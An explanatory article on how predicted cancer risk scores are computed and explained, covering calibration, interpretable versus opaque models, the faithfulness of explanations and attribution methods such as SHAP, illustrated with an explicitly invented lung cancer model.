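# Explaining a Patient's Predicted Cancer Risk: How Explanations Are Made, Checked and Used

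## What a five-year cancer risk score says, and what it means to explain one

A cancer risk model is a formula or computer program that takes facts from a person's health record and returns the probability that they will develop a particular cancer within a set time. Doctors have had simple versions for decades, often a points chart or an online calculator based on age, smoking and a few other facts. Newer models learn from the electronic records of hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and some use thousands of facts about each patient. The output is usually a single number, such as a 9% chance of lung cancer within five years.

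Explaining the score means saying which entries in the patient's record raised it, by how much, and compared with whom. The explanation may be a bar chart, a list of weights, or a paragraph written by a language model, the kind of AI system used in chatbots. Errors in it can be hard to notice, because a paragraph can agree with everything a doctor knows about lung cancer and still contradict the calculation that produced the score.

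Five-year absolute risk is the probability that a person will be diagnosed with the disease within five years, given the information the model has about them. Relative risk instead compares a person's risk with that of others, so five times the usual risk may be large or very small, depending on the usual risk. Two models given different information about the same person can return different absolute risks without either being wrong.

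### From the record to the number

A health record is mostly a dated list of diagnosis codes, prescriptions, test results and procedures, along with free-text notes. Before a model can use it, someone has to decide how to turn each kind of entry into a number. A diagnosis code usually becomes 1 if it appears before some cut-off date and 0 if it doesn't. Smoking status is coded as never, former or current. A blood test can be entered as the measured value, or as a yes or no for whether that value is outside the normal range. A prescription can be entered as a yes or no, or as a count.

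These choices lose information and can make different patients look the same. A 0 for a lung disease means that no code for it appears, so a patient whose doctor never tested their breathing gets the same 0 as a patient with healthy lungs. If a patient never had a blood test, there is no value to record, so the developer has to fill in a typical one, add a separate marker for "not measured", or pick a type of model that accepts missing values.

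Park, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, used data from the All of Us Research Program, a US cohort that joins health records to genetic data and surveys. They built a model for each cancer with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each model had about 27,000 inputs. The main models included only conditions recorded at least 12 months before the cancer diagnosis. This gap excludes most of the codes added once a doctor suspects a tumour, which would make prediction look much easier than it is.

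The oldest common way to get from inputs to a probability is logistic regression. Each input has a weight, and the model adds up the weights that apply to the patient. The sum can be any number, positive or negative, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so the model treats the sum as log-odds: the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Turning it back into a risk takes one step:

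p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Take an invented model for lung cancer. Its weights come from no data and are no guide to anyone's real risk.

log-odds = −6.0 + 0.7 for each decade of age over 60 + 1.6 if the person currently smokes + 0.5 if the record lists COPD + 0.9 if platelets are raised

The invented patient is 70, smokes, has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) on record, and has a raised count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The sum is −6.0 + 0.7 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 = −2.3, which the formula turns into a five-year risk of 9.1%. A 60-year-old with none of these three risk factors has a sum of −6.0, which gives a risk of 0.25%.

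Weights add up on the log-odds scale, but the same weight changes the percentage by different amounts depending on the starting risk. If the invented 60-year-old took up smoking, the extra 1.6 would raise the risk from 0.25% to 1.2%, about one percentage point. For the 70-year-old patient, the same 1.6 is the difference between 2.0% and 9.1%, about seven points. So "how much of my 9% comes from smoking?" has no answer until someone chooses a scale and a person to compare with. SHAP values, a widely used way of dividing a score among its inputs, settle this by averaging.

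Many cancer models use a different formula, because people drop out of view. Some move away or die of something else before the five years are up, and plain logistic regression has no good place for them. The Cox model handles this by working with the hazard, the rate at which diagnoses occur among people who are still free of the disease. Its five-year risk is

risk = 1 − S0(5)^exp(score)

Here S0(5) is the baseline survival, the chance that a person with a score of zero goes five years without the diagnosis, and exp(score) is the ratio of the patient's hazard to that person's. Suppose the invented weights were hazard weights and S0(5) were 0.9975. The patient's score would be 0.7 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 3.7, the hazard about 40 times the baseline, and the risk 1 − 0.9975^40.4, or 9.6%. This is close to the logistic answer because odds and hazards are nearly equal when risks are small. The plain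 formula treats people who die of heart disease as if they had merely left the study. Among elderly smokers this overstates the chance of ever getting the cancer diagnosis, so more careful models also estimate the risk of dying from other causes.

Tree-based models and neural networks have no short list of weights like this. They also output a probability, but they compute it using thousands of branches or multiplications.

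### How to tell whether a score is any good

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to people who go on to have cancer than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC also depends on who is in the test group. If the group mixes 40-year-olds with 80-year-olds, a model that uses only age will have a respectable AUROC.

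A risk model is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often the diagnosis occurs. Of all the people given a score of 9%, about nine in a hundred should be diagnosed within five years. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged. *Zero-Shot Lung Cancer Risk Prediction From Longitudinal Electronic Health Records* uses language models to read a patient's history and return a score from 1 to 10 for lung cancer within a year. These scores may rank patients well, but a 7 can't be read as a probability until someone counts how many of the patients who scored 7 developed lung cancer within the year.

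The same study had a test group of 500 people with lung cancer and 125,000 without, or one case in every 251 people. In that group, a hypothetical tool that caught 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged only 10% of everyone else would flag 400 people with cancer and 12,500 without, so about 97% of its alarms would be false.

A score prompts action only when it crosses an action threshold, the risk above which a doctor or health service offers a further test, a referral or a treatment. For example, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) sorts people into low, moderate and high cardiovascular risk with cut-offs at 7.5% and 20%, in line with cholesterol guidelines that recommend a medium-intensity statin for people at moderate risk or above. The invented lung cancer model uses a threshold of 5%, so the patient at 9.1% is over it.

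Park and colleagues set their cut-offs differently, by the share of the population that would count as high-risk. For pancreatic cancer, they compared the 1% of people with the highest model scores with the 1% or so who carry a relevant inherited mutation. The cancer was 15.3 times as common in the high-scoring group as in the general population, and 4.7 times as common among the mutation carriers. Under such a rule, whether a patient gets a scan depends partly on other people's scores, and a full explanation of why the clinic called would have to mention that.

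### The current range of models

A clinic could run the smaller models from a single blood sample and a short history. *Machine learning for population-level risk prediction of future cholangiocarcinoma* predicts cancer of the bile ducts, which 649 of 487,495 people developed in UK Biobank, a long-running British study that holds volunteers' samples and health records. The researchers started with more than 150 inputs, including genetics, then made versions with only ten and five routine ones. *Machine learning predicts hepatocellular carcinoma risk from routine clinical data* does something similar for the most common liver cancer, with 983 cases among more than 900,000 people.

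At the other end, a single model can forecast many diseases. Delphi-2M, a modified language model described in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*, forecasts 1,258 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Park and colleagues also tried foundation models, which learn general patterns from many patient histories before being adapted to a particular disease. One of these, MOTOR, reached an AUROC of 0.869 for lung cancer three years ahead, while XGBoost reached 0.820 one year ahead. MOTOR also had laboratory data that XGBoost lacked, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Results vary more between cancers than between methods. With diagnoses as the only input, XGBoost's AUROC ranged from 0.59 for stomach cancer to 0.90 for prostate cancer.

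Paul-Henry Koop of the Technical University of Dresden and colleagues presented the broadest recent comparison at the October 2026 congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). According to Europa Press' *Los modelos de aprendizaje automático podrían ayudar a identificar a personas* (2026), the team built about 500 models for 20 common cancers using data from 463,620 UK Biobank participants, 57,055 of whom developed cancer over roughly 18 years of follow-up. The team tested the models on participants from Scotland and Wales, on 42,036 people in All of Us and on more than three million people in a Japanese database.

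The models beat traditional statistical methods. For a combined outcome covering the cancers whose risk can be estimated from routine clinical data, the AUROC was 0.83 at 15 years. The models predicted lung, oesophageal and liver cancer well, but were much less accurate for ovarian, breast and cervical cancer. Most of the predictive power came from ordinary blood tests and medical history, and genetic data and metabolomics (broad measurements of small molecules in the blood) added only a little. This makes a score easier to explain, since the reasons will mostly be things that a doctor can look up in the record. The study was retrospective, and HealthDesk's *Modelli di apprendimento automatico possono contribuire a valutare il rischio* (2026) notes that further research is needed to find out whether the approach brings earlier diagnoses or better outcomes.

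Koop's team also built PRE-Screen, a tool that lets AI agents (language models that can operate other software) run the risk models in a consistent way. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given language agents a large collection of clinical risk tools. Agents with PRE-Screen predicted considerably better than agents without it, so there is a good case for having a dedicated model calculate the risk instead of asking a language model to estimate it. But any reasons the agent then gives for the score come from a language model that did not calculate it.

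### Cancer to come and cancer already there

When a patient starts coughing blood, the doctor wants to know whether the patient has cancer now, not the risk over the next five years. Separate models are built for that purpose, and *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* reviews them; every study in the review had symptoms among its inputs. These models also output probabilities of cancer, so the two kinds are easy to confuse, but a 9% chance that a tumour is present today calls for a different response from a 9% chance of a diagnosis in the next five years.

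Some systems both diagnose cancer and predict it. *Advancing cancer detection and treatment using longitudinal routine clinical data* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Cell*, July 2026) describes Oncoformer, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that combines health records with chest X-rays. It was trained on a Chinese cohort of 3.67 million people with 17.7 million clinical visits. Its AUROC was 0.956 for diagnosing cancer and 0.869 for predicting cancer up to a year before diagnosis. Neither figure measures how well it predicts five-year risk, and a model that predicts cancer up to a year ahead may owe a good part of its accuracy to detecting existing tumours that nobody has found yet.

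In Koop's study, the team left cancers from the first year of follow-up out of the relevant analysis to limit the influence of hidden disease. Even so, predictions for acute myeloid leukaemia and multiple myeloma, two cancers of the blood and bone marrow, got worse as the time horizon grew longer. The researchers take this as a sign that some short-term predictions detect early traces of cancers already present. Such traces can't explain all of the results, because blood tests kept some predictive value for cancers diagnosed more than five years later.

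So a five-year score can combine the chance that a tumour is already growing with the chance that one will start. The invented patient's raised platelets and smoking both go into the 9.1%. Some tumours release substances that make the body produce more platelets, so the raised count could be a sign of a lung cancer that is already there, in which case a scan should happen soon. Smoking raises the patient's risk for years to come.

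### Three questions behind "why is my risk 9%?"

A patient who asks this may want to know what the model computed. For the invented patient, the complete answer is that the model started at −6.0, added 1.6 for smoking, 0.9 for platelets, 0.7 for age and 0.5 for COPD, and converted the total of −2.3 into 9.1%. Checking this requires no medical knowledge. Asbestos, family history and the number of years the patient has smoked did not affect the score, however much they affect lung cancer risk, because the model has no input for them.

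More often, probably, the patient wants to know what causes lung cancer, and why they in particular might get it. The weights don't show this, because a model learns which facts are associated with later diagnoses, whether or not they cause the cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but we know this from decades of other research, not from the 1.6. Raised platelets are more likely to result from a tumour than to cause one, and a drug that lowered the count would improve the patient's score without affecting the tumour. It is harder to say whether COPD is a cause. Smoking causes COPD too, so the COPD code may partly reflect how heavily the person has smoked, which a yes or no for current smoking doesn't capture.

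A risk score can predict a disease well without showing what causes it. Researchers at University College London tested doctors' heart disease calculators on cancer, and HospiMedica's *Existing Cardiovascular Risk Calculators Predict Several Common Cancers* (2026) reports that they predict certain cancers about as well as they predict heart attacks and strokes. The calculators weren't built to predict cancer, but they can do so because age, body mass index and smoking matter to both kinds of disease.

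On the sceptical reading, the question is whether 9% is right. One patient's outcome can't settle that, since 91 out of 100 people with a 9% risk won't get cancer within five years. It has to be judged by the model's calibration, preferably among people who resemble the patient, and a model that is well calibrated in one country may not be in another. Two well-calibrated models can also give the same patient different risks. A model that used only age would give every 70-year-old the average risk for 70-year-olds, which could be perfectly calibrated but much too low for a smoker with COPD.

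The record may also be wrong. If the invented patient quit smoking ten years ago and nobody updated the entry, the model will calculate correctly from outdated information. An accurate explanation of the calculation lets the patient see "current smoker, +1.6" and object, whereas the score alone doesn't show that entry.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study explanation distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it matches the model. An explanation can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

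An explanation can seem plausible to a doctor, and even be true of the patient, but still explain the score poorly. Suppose a language model writes to the invented patient that the 9.1% score is high because of forty years of smoking, damaged lungs and a father who had lung cancer. The risk model has no input for how long the patient smoked or for the father's cancer, and the letter omits the platelet count, which added more to the score than anything except smoking. That omission could do harm, because the platelet count is the one item that might point to a tumour already present.

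A faithful explanation can also be hard to believe. Suppose the invented weight for COPD had been −0.5, because the hospital that supplied the data scanned its COPD patients every year and had found most of their tumours before the five years began. A faithful explanation would then have to show the patient that COPD lowered the score. Few doctors would believe it, and they would be right to doubt the model's use in a hospital with no such scans. The explanation would still be useful, because it would reveal a fault that a more believable one would have hidden.

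A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but checking its faithfulness requires comparing it with the model. The invented patient could catch the letter's mistakes with a pocket calculator if the model had only four weights and a constant. Neither the patient nor the doctor could do this for a model with 27,000 inputs and hundreds of decision trees, though the letter would be just as plausible.

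## Choosing between a readable model and a separate explanation of an opaque one

A hospital that wants to explain its risk scores can use a model simple enough to read, or a complicated, opaque model with a second program that explains the scores afterwards. Researchers call the first kind of model interpretable, because its own calculation can serve as the explanation, and they call the second program's output a post hoc explanation. A post hoc explanation can contradict the score, but an interpretable model's calculation can't, because it produced the score.

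### How to read a simple model for one patient

The invented lung cancer model is a logistic regression, so you can read it by listing the weights behind the patient's 9.1% risk. Each weight also corresponds to a fixed multiplier on the odds of a diagnosis. The weight for smoking is 1.6, so smoking multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5, whatever else is in the record.

A points score is a regression with small whole numbers for weights, so that a doctor can add it up without a computer. If one point stands for 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the invented model gives 3 points for smoking, 2 for raised platelets, 1 for COPD and 1 for each decade over 60. The invented patient has 7 points, which convert to log-odds of −6.0 + 3.5 = −2.5 and a risk of 7.6%, compared with 9.1% under the original regression. Such a gap can change a decision. The action threshold is 5%, and without the COPD code the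 same patient would have a risk of 5.7% under the regression but 4.7% under the points score, and so would miss a scan because of rounding. "You have 6 points" would still be a faithful explanation of the lower figure.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, warns against this kind of rounding in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that searches directly for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10. It minimises

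average logistic loss + λ × number of inputs used

The logistic loss measures how badly the predictions fit the data, and ordinary logistic regression minimises it too. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much fit to give up to drop one input. The search is computationally hard, which is one reason developers often don't attempt it.

An additive model has a curve for each input instead of a weight:

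log-odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(platelet count) + f₃(smoking) + …

A reader finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of each curve and takes the curve's height there. A regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The invented model adds 0.9 for any raised platelet count, whereas a curve could add 0.3 for a slightly raised count and 1.4 for a very high one.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained additive models on hospital data and used heat maps to show how some pairs of inputs act together. In their model of death from pneumonia, the curve for age is flat up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. They shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so +0.35 means that age adds 0.35 more to the patient's score than it does on average.

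Their second model predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, each shown as a curve or heat map. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%. The four largest contributions, on the log-odds scale, came from 40 hospital stays in total (+0.31), 19 in the past year (+0.30), 10 in the past six months (+0.28) and 4 in the past three months (+0.21). The next two came from an antibiotic and a heart drug. No doctor is going to read all the terms at the bedside, and these top six add up to only about 1.5, less than a third of the roughly 5 needed to get from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93%.

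### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

In Rudin's argument, a post hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the copy matched the opaque model for every patient, the hospital could use the copy instead. A copy simple enough to be useful must therefore differ from the opaque model for some patients. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for one in ten, and a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is one of them. Rudin concludes that the doctor can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the opaque model either.

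The errors may also fall on the patients who matter most. If the four invented weights were secret, someone might explain the model with a copy that used only age, smoking and COPD. The copy would match the original for most patients, because most people's platelets are normal. For the invented patient, whose platelets are raised, it would give a risk of 3.9% instead of 9.1%. All its errors would be in people with raised platelets, some of whom may already have a tumour.

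In that example the doctor could catch the error by running both models and comparing the results. This partly answers Rudin, but the comparison won't reveal a copy that gets the right number from the wrong inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a copy that uses race can closely match the scores of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a model. In the same way, a copy of a cancer model could attribute risk to COPD when the original had calculated it from smoking.

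Rudin's argument has less force against explanations that don't imitate the model. The statement "If the record listed this patient as a non-smoker, the model would return 2.0%" is far simpler than the invented model but exactly true of it, and anyone can confirm it by running the model again. However, it is incomplete, and a reader might mistake it for a full explanation. Rudin suggests calling most post hoc output "summaries of predictions", which would make that mistake less likely.

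Distrust of the explanation doesn't justify distrust of the model, because a hospital can test a model's calibration without knowing how the model works. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanation but reach a conclusion closer to this view. They think such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which people feel they understand the model but know only an imitation of it. A tiny change in the input may produce a very different explanation, and after a medical error the explanation may mislead investigators about the cause. They argue that regulators should therefore stop demanding explanations for opaque models and ask for good clinical trials instead.

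Babic and colleagues would accept an opaque model for detecting abnormal heart rhythms if it were more accurate. For deciding who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they want an interpretable model even at some loss of accuracy, because a fair procedure needs rules that people can see in advance. A five-year cancer score could resemble either case, depending on how scans are allocated. Accuracy matters most if everyone above the threshold gets a scan. But if the clinic has a fixed number of scans and ranks its patients, patients compete for them and have a stronger claim to see the rules.

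In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver the promised trust and transparency when used to explain predictions for individual patients. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi worries that advice that seems transparent makes people overconfident, and would reserve explanations for auditing a model and catching its biases.

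In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that the objection applies more to images than to health records. If software highlights part of a scan, the doctor has to guess what it detected there. A blood glucose value has a plain meaning, so the doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the score. That is true, but it only helps the doctor judge whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Cinà and colleagues themselves advise using a simple interpretable model whenever possible.

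Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) give the fullest defence of these explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They concede that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that approximations can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false in detail, and doctors often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them. They cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change. In another, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest X-rays when heat maps marked the areas that had influenced the system.

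This is good evidence that post hoc explanations can be useful, but it doesn't answer Rudin's argument, since some of the explanations are still wrong and the reader still can't tell which. The X-ray result also may not apply to risk scores. A radiologist can check the marked area for a lesion, but a doctor who reads that platelets added 0.9 to a five-year risk can't make a similar check, because the outcome is years away.

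### The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project learned readable if-then rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

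Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than average. Caruana and colleagues explain that this was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected for asthma, for instance by removing it from the inputs, but they worried that nobody could say what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change by hand.

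Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. A developer can remove or redraw the model's terms for such conditions.

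The heart rate curve had a strange shape for another reason. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor who saw "heart rate: 0" among the reasons for a score could easily misread it, so Cinà and colleagues' point about plain meanings needs some qualification here.

Reading the model revealed the asthma pattern, but recognizing the danger required medical knowledge. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, though it needs repair before it guides treatment. Old records are a poor test of the repair because the asthmatic patients in them received intensive care and mostly survived, so the safer model may look less accurate on those records.

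A post hoc explanation of the neural network might also have revealed the asthma pattern. Rudin concedes this about a similar case, in which a network had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the equipment and not the disease. The additive model's advantage is that a developer who has looked at all 56 of its curves and heat maps has seen everything it can do. A post hoc explanation can reveal one bad pattern without showing how many others there are.

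### When a simple model counts as explained

People often call regressions and decision trees interpretable without testing the claim. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test in which someone divides the model into parts, states what each part does, and supports each statement with evidence such as a derivation or an experiment. They then do the same for how the parts combine, up to the whole model. If these statements cover everything, the model is inherently explainable. A model that fails the test might still be explainable in some other way.

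In a regression with 10,000 inputs, each input has one weight, so the individual parts are easy to understand. But saying that 10,000 weighted inputs add up to the prediction explains very little, and unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, there may be no better explanation. Park and colleagues' cancer models have about 27,000 inputs, so replacing their decision trees with a logistic regression wouldn't be enough to make them readable. For most neural networks, the difficulty is finding the parts. Even a tiny network with 4 inputs and two layers of 16 units has 336 connections and about 10^101 possible subsets of them to consider.

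The criterion doesn't cover whether the model is correct. Merry and colleagues note that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong", and a small regression with the asthma pattern in it would still meet the criterion.

Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a Cox model that about a third of New Zealand's general practices use to estimate five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. PREDICT has separate equations for women and men, each with 12 inputs and three interactions (terms that let one input change the effect of another). A 56-year-old woman with average blood pressure and cholesterol and every other input at its reference value has a five-year risk of 1.7%. If she smokes, her hazard is 1.86 times as high and her risk is 3.1%. They explain each of the 12 inputs, then four groups of inputs, then the whole sum, and conclude that PREDICT passes the test.

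But some of their prose contradicts the coefficients printed beside it. It puts the extra risk for ex-smokers at 15–25%, while the hazard ratios are 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, or 8–9%. It also gives a hazard ratio of about 2.0 for diabetes at age 40. For women, the coefficients give

0.544 − 0.0223 × (40 − 56.1) = 0.903

and e^0.903 is about 2.5. For men the answer is 2.2. At age 70 the prose errs the other way, with a ratio of about 1.4, where the coefficients give 1.3 for women and 1.2 for men.

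Perplexity, an AI search tool, produced the first draft of this explanation after 2 minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of computing. Merry and colleagues then spent about two hours refining it. They report checking every claim against the original studies, but the paper still has a blank placeholder for the number of hours this took. People also make mistakes without AI. For example, Caruana and colleagues write that six terms adding up to more than 1.5 triple a patient's odds of readmission, but a sum of 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

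Someone explaining a readable model in words can still get it wrong, but the mistakes are easy to find if the model's coefficients are published.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

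The table compares the AUROCs of readable and opaque models on Caruana and colleagues' two hospital tasks, on 40 general datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), and on two standard test sets in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026). The opaque models are boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost.

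| Data | Points score | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | – | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days | – | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 40 general datasets (mean) | – | – | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| Breast cancer test set | 0.990 | 0.995 | – | 0.992 |
| Adult income test set | 0.881 | 0.891 | – | 0.894 |

Additive models do about as well as boosted trees here. On the 24 of the 40 datasets that are real rather than synthetic, the best boosted trees scored 0.909 and additive models 0.908, which gives little reason to give up a readable model. Points scores are riskier. In the comparison that included the breast cancer set, the RiskSLIM score had an AUROC of 0.500 on another dataset, no better than chance, while logistic regression reached 0.684.

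Some medical results favour opaque models. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares XGBoost with a transparent score for hospital patients' risk of falling. XGBoost ranked patients by risk more accurately, but it was more sensitive to where the researchers set the boundary between risk levels. Koop's team also found that their cancer models beat traditional statistical methods, but this doesn't show that they would beat an additive model with a curve for each blood test.

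Readable models are harder to build from raw signals, because a single point on a heart tracing means nothing by itself. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) uses a large neural network to turn the tracing into 71 predictors, then a readable additive model to combine these with seven clinical facts. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.828, the highest in the comparison. A doctor can see how much each predictor added to the score, but not how the network got that predictor from the tracing.

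None of these figures comes from a five-year cancer forecast, so a developer would have to build and test a readable model to learn how much less accurate it would be than an opaque one for that task.

### What should decide the choice

The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a model with higher accuracy on test data doesn't necessarily benefit patients more. Doctors may ignore or misuse a model they don't understand, so a slightly less accurate model that they do understand could do more good. Either side could be right about a particular clinic, and finding out would take a trial there.

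The developer should first train both kinds of model on the same records and compare them at the action threshold. The most useful figure is how many more cancers the opaque model would catch for the same number of scans. AUROC doesn't measure this, and *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) warns against relying on it, because a badly calibrated model can do harm by misstating absolute risk. Rudin would require any company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

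If the difference is small, the hospital should use the interpretable model, provided it has few enough inputs for someone to read all of it. Doctors can then also allow for factors the model leaves out. For example, a doctor who can see that the invented model ignores asbestos will treat 9.1% as too low for a retired shipyard worker.

A hospital that already has an opaque model may be able to replace it with a readable copy. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this with nomograms, printed scales for adding up a patient's risk by hand, and tests the approach on later heart transplant patients. Once the copy makes the predictions, its differences from the original affect the accuracy of those predictions, which the hospital can measure, but no longer make the explanation false.

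If the opaque model clearly catches more cancers, a hospital would find it hard to justify the simpler model to the people whose tumours it missed. The case for the simpler model is stronger when patients compete for a fixed number of scans. A hospital that chooses the opaque model should test the explanations against the model on individual patients before putting any in a letter.

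## Computing how much each item in the record contributed

An opaque model has no short list of weights to read, so a hospital needs a second program to divide the score among the entries in the record. Each entry's share is called its contribution, or attribution. Most programs use one of four methods: removing one input at a time, SHAP values, local surrogate models or integrated gradients. All four measure how the score changes when the record changes, but they use different changes and combine the results differently.

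The invented lung cancer model is a good test case because all its weights are known. They are 1.6 for smoking, 0.9 for raised platelets, 0.7 for each decade over 60 and 0.5 for COPD. All four apply to the invented 70-year-old patient, whose predicted risk is 9.1%. Every worked calculation below uses this model or an invented variation on it.

### Removing one input at a time

The simplest method requires only running the model. The program scores the patient's record, changes one entry to its value in a comparison patient, called the reference, then scores the record again and notes the drop in the score. It restores the entry before moving on to the next. Here the reference is the 60-year-old with no risk factors, whose risk is 0.25%.

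| Change to the invented patient's record | Log-odds | Five-year risk | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −2.3 | 9.1% | – |
| Current smoker to non-smoker | −3.9 | 2.0% | 7.1 |
| Raised platelets to normal | −3.2 | 3.9% | 5.2 |
| Age 70 to 60 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 4.4 |
| COPD to no COPD | −2.8 | 5.7% | 3.4 |

The four drops add up to about 20 percentage points, more than twice the total risk of 9.1%. Each drop measures an input's effect with the other three still in place, when the same weight adds the most percentage points. Much of the 9.1% arises only when several factors occur together, and that part is counted in the drop for each of those factors.

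Each row is still a true statement about the model. "Without the smoking entry, the score would be 2.0%" is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the model can check it. But it is a mistake to read the 7.1-point drop as smoking's share of the 9.1% score.

Removing one item at a time can also understate how much an item contributed. Suppose a different invented model adds 1.6 if the record contains either a smoking code or a prescription for nicotine patches. For a patient with both, removing either one changes nothing, so each is credited with zero, although together they account for the whole 1.6. Health records contain many such overlaps. A person with diabetes may have a diagnosis code, a prescription for metformin and a high glucose reading, and if a model uses all three, removing one may barely change its prediction.

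### SHAP values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's value depends on who else is on the team. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) grouped several earlier uses of this idea in machine learning under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and the reference score.

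The program starts from the reference record and switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, recording how much the score rises at each step. It repeats this for every possible order, then averages the rises for each input.

An example with two inputs, smoking and platelets, shows how this works. The invented patient's age stays at 70 and COPD stays on the record. With neither smoking nor platelets included, the risk is 0.8%. Adding smoking first raises the risk by 3.1 points to 3.9%, and adding platelets then raises it by 5.2 points to 9.1%. Adding platelets first raises the risk by 1.2 points to 2.0%, and adding smoking then raises it by 7.1 points to the same 9.1%. Averaged over the two orders, smoking contributes 5.1 points and platelets contribute 3.2. Together they account for the full 8.3-point rise from 0.8% to 9.1%.

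With all four inputs there are 24 orders but only 16 different records to score, because it doesn't matter in which order the earlier inputs arrived. The Shapley formula uses this to shorten the sum:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

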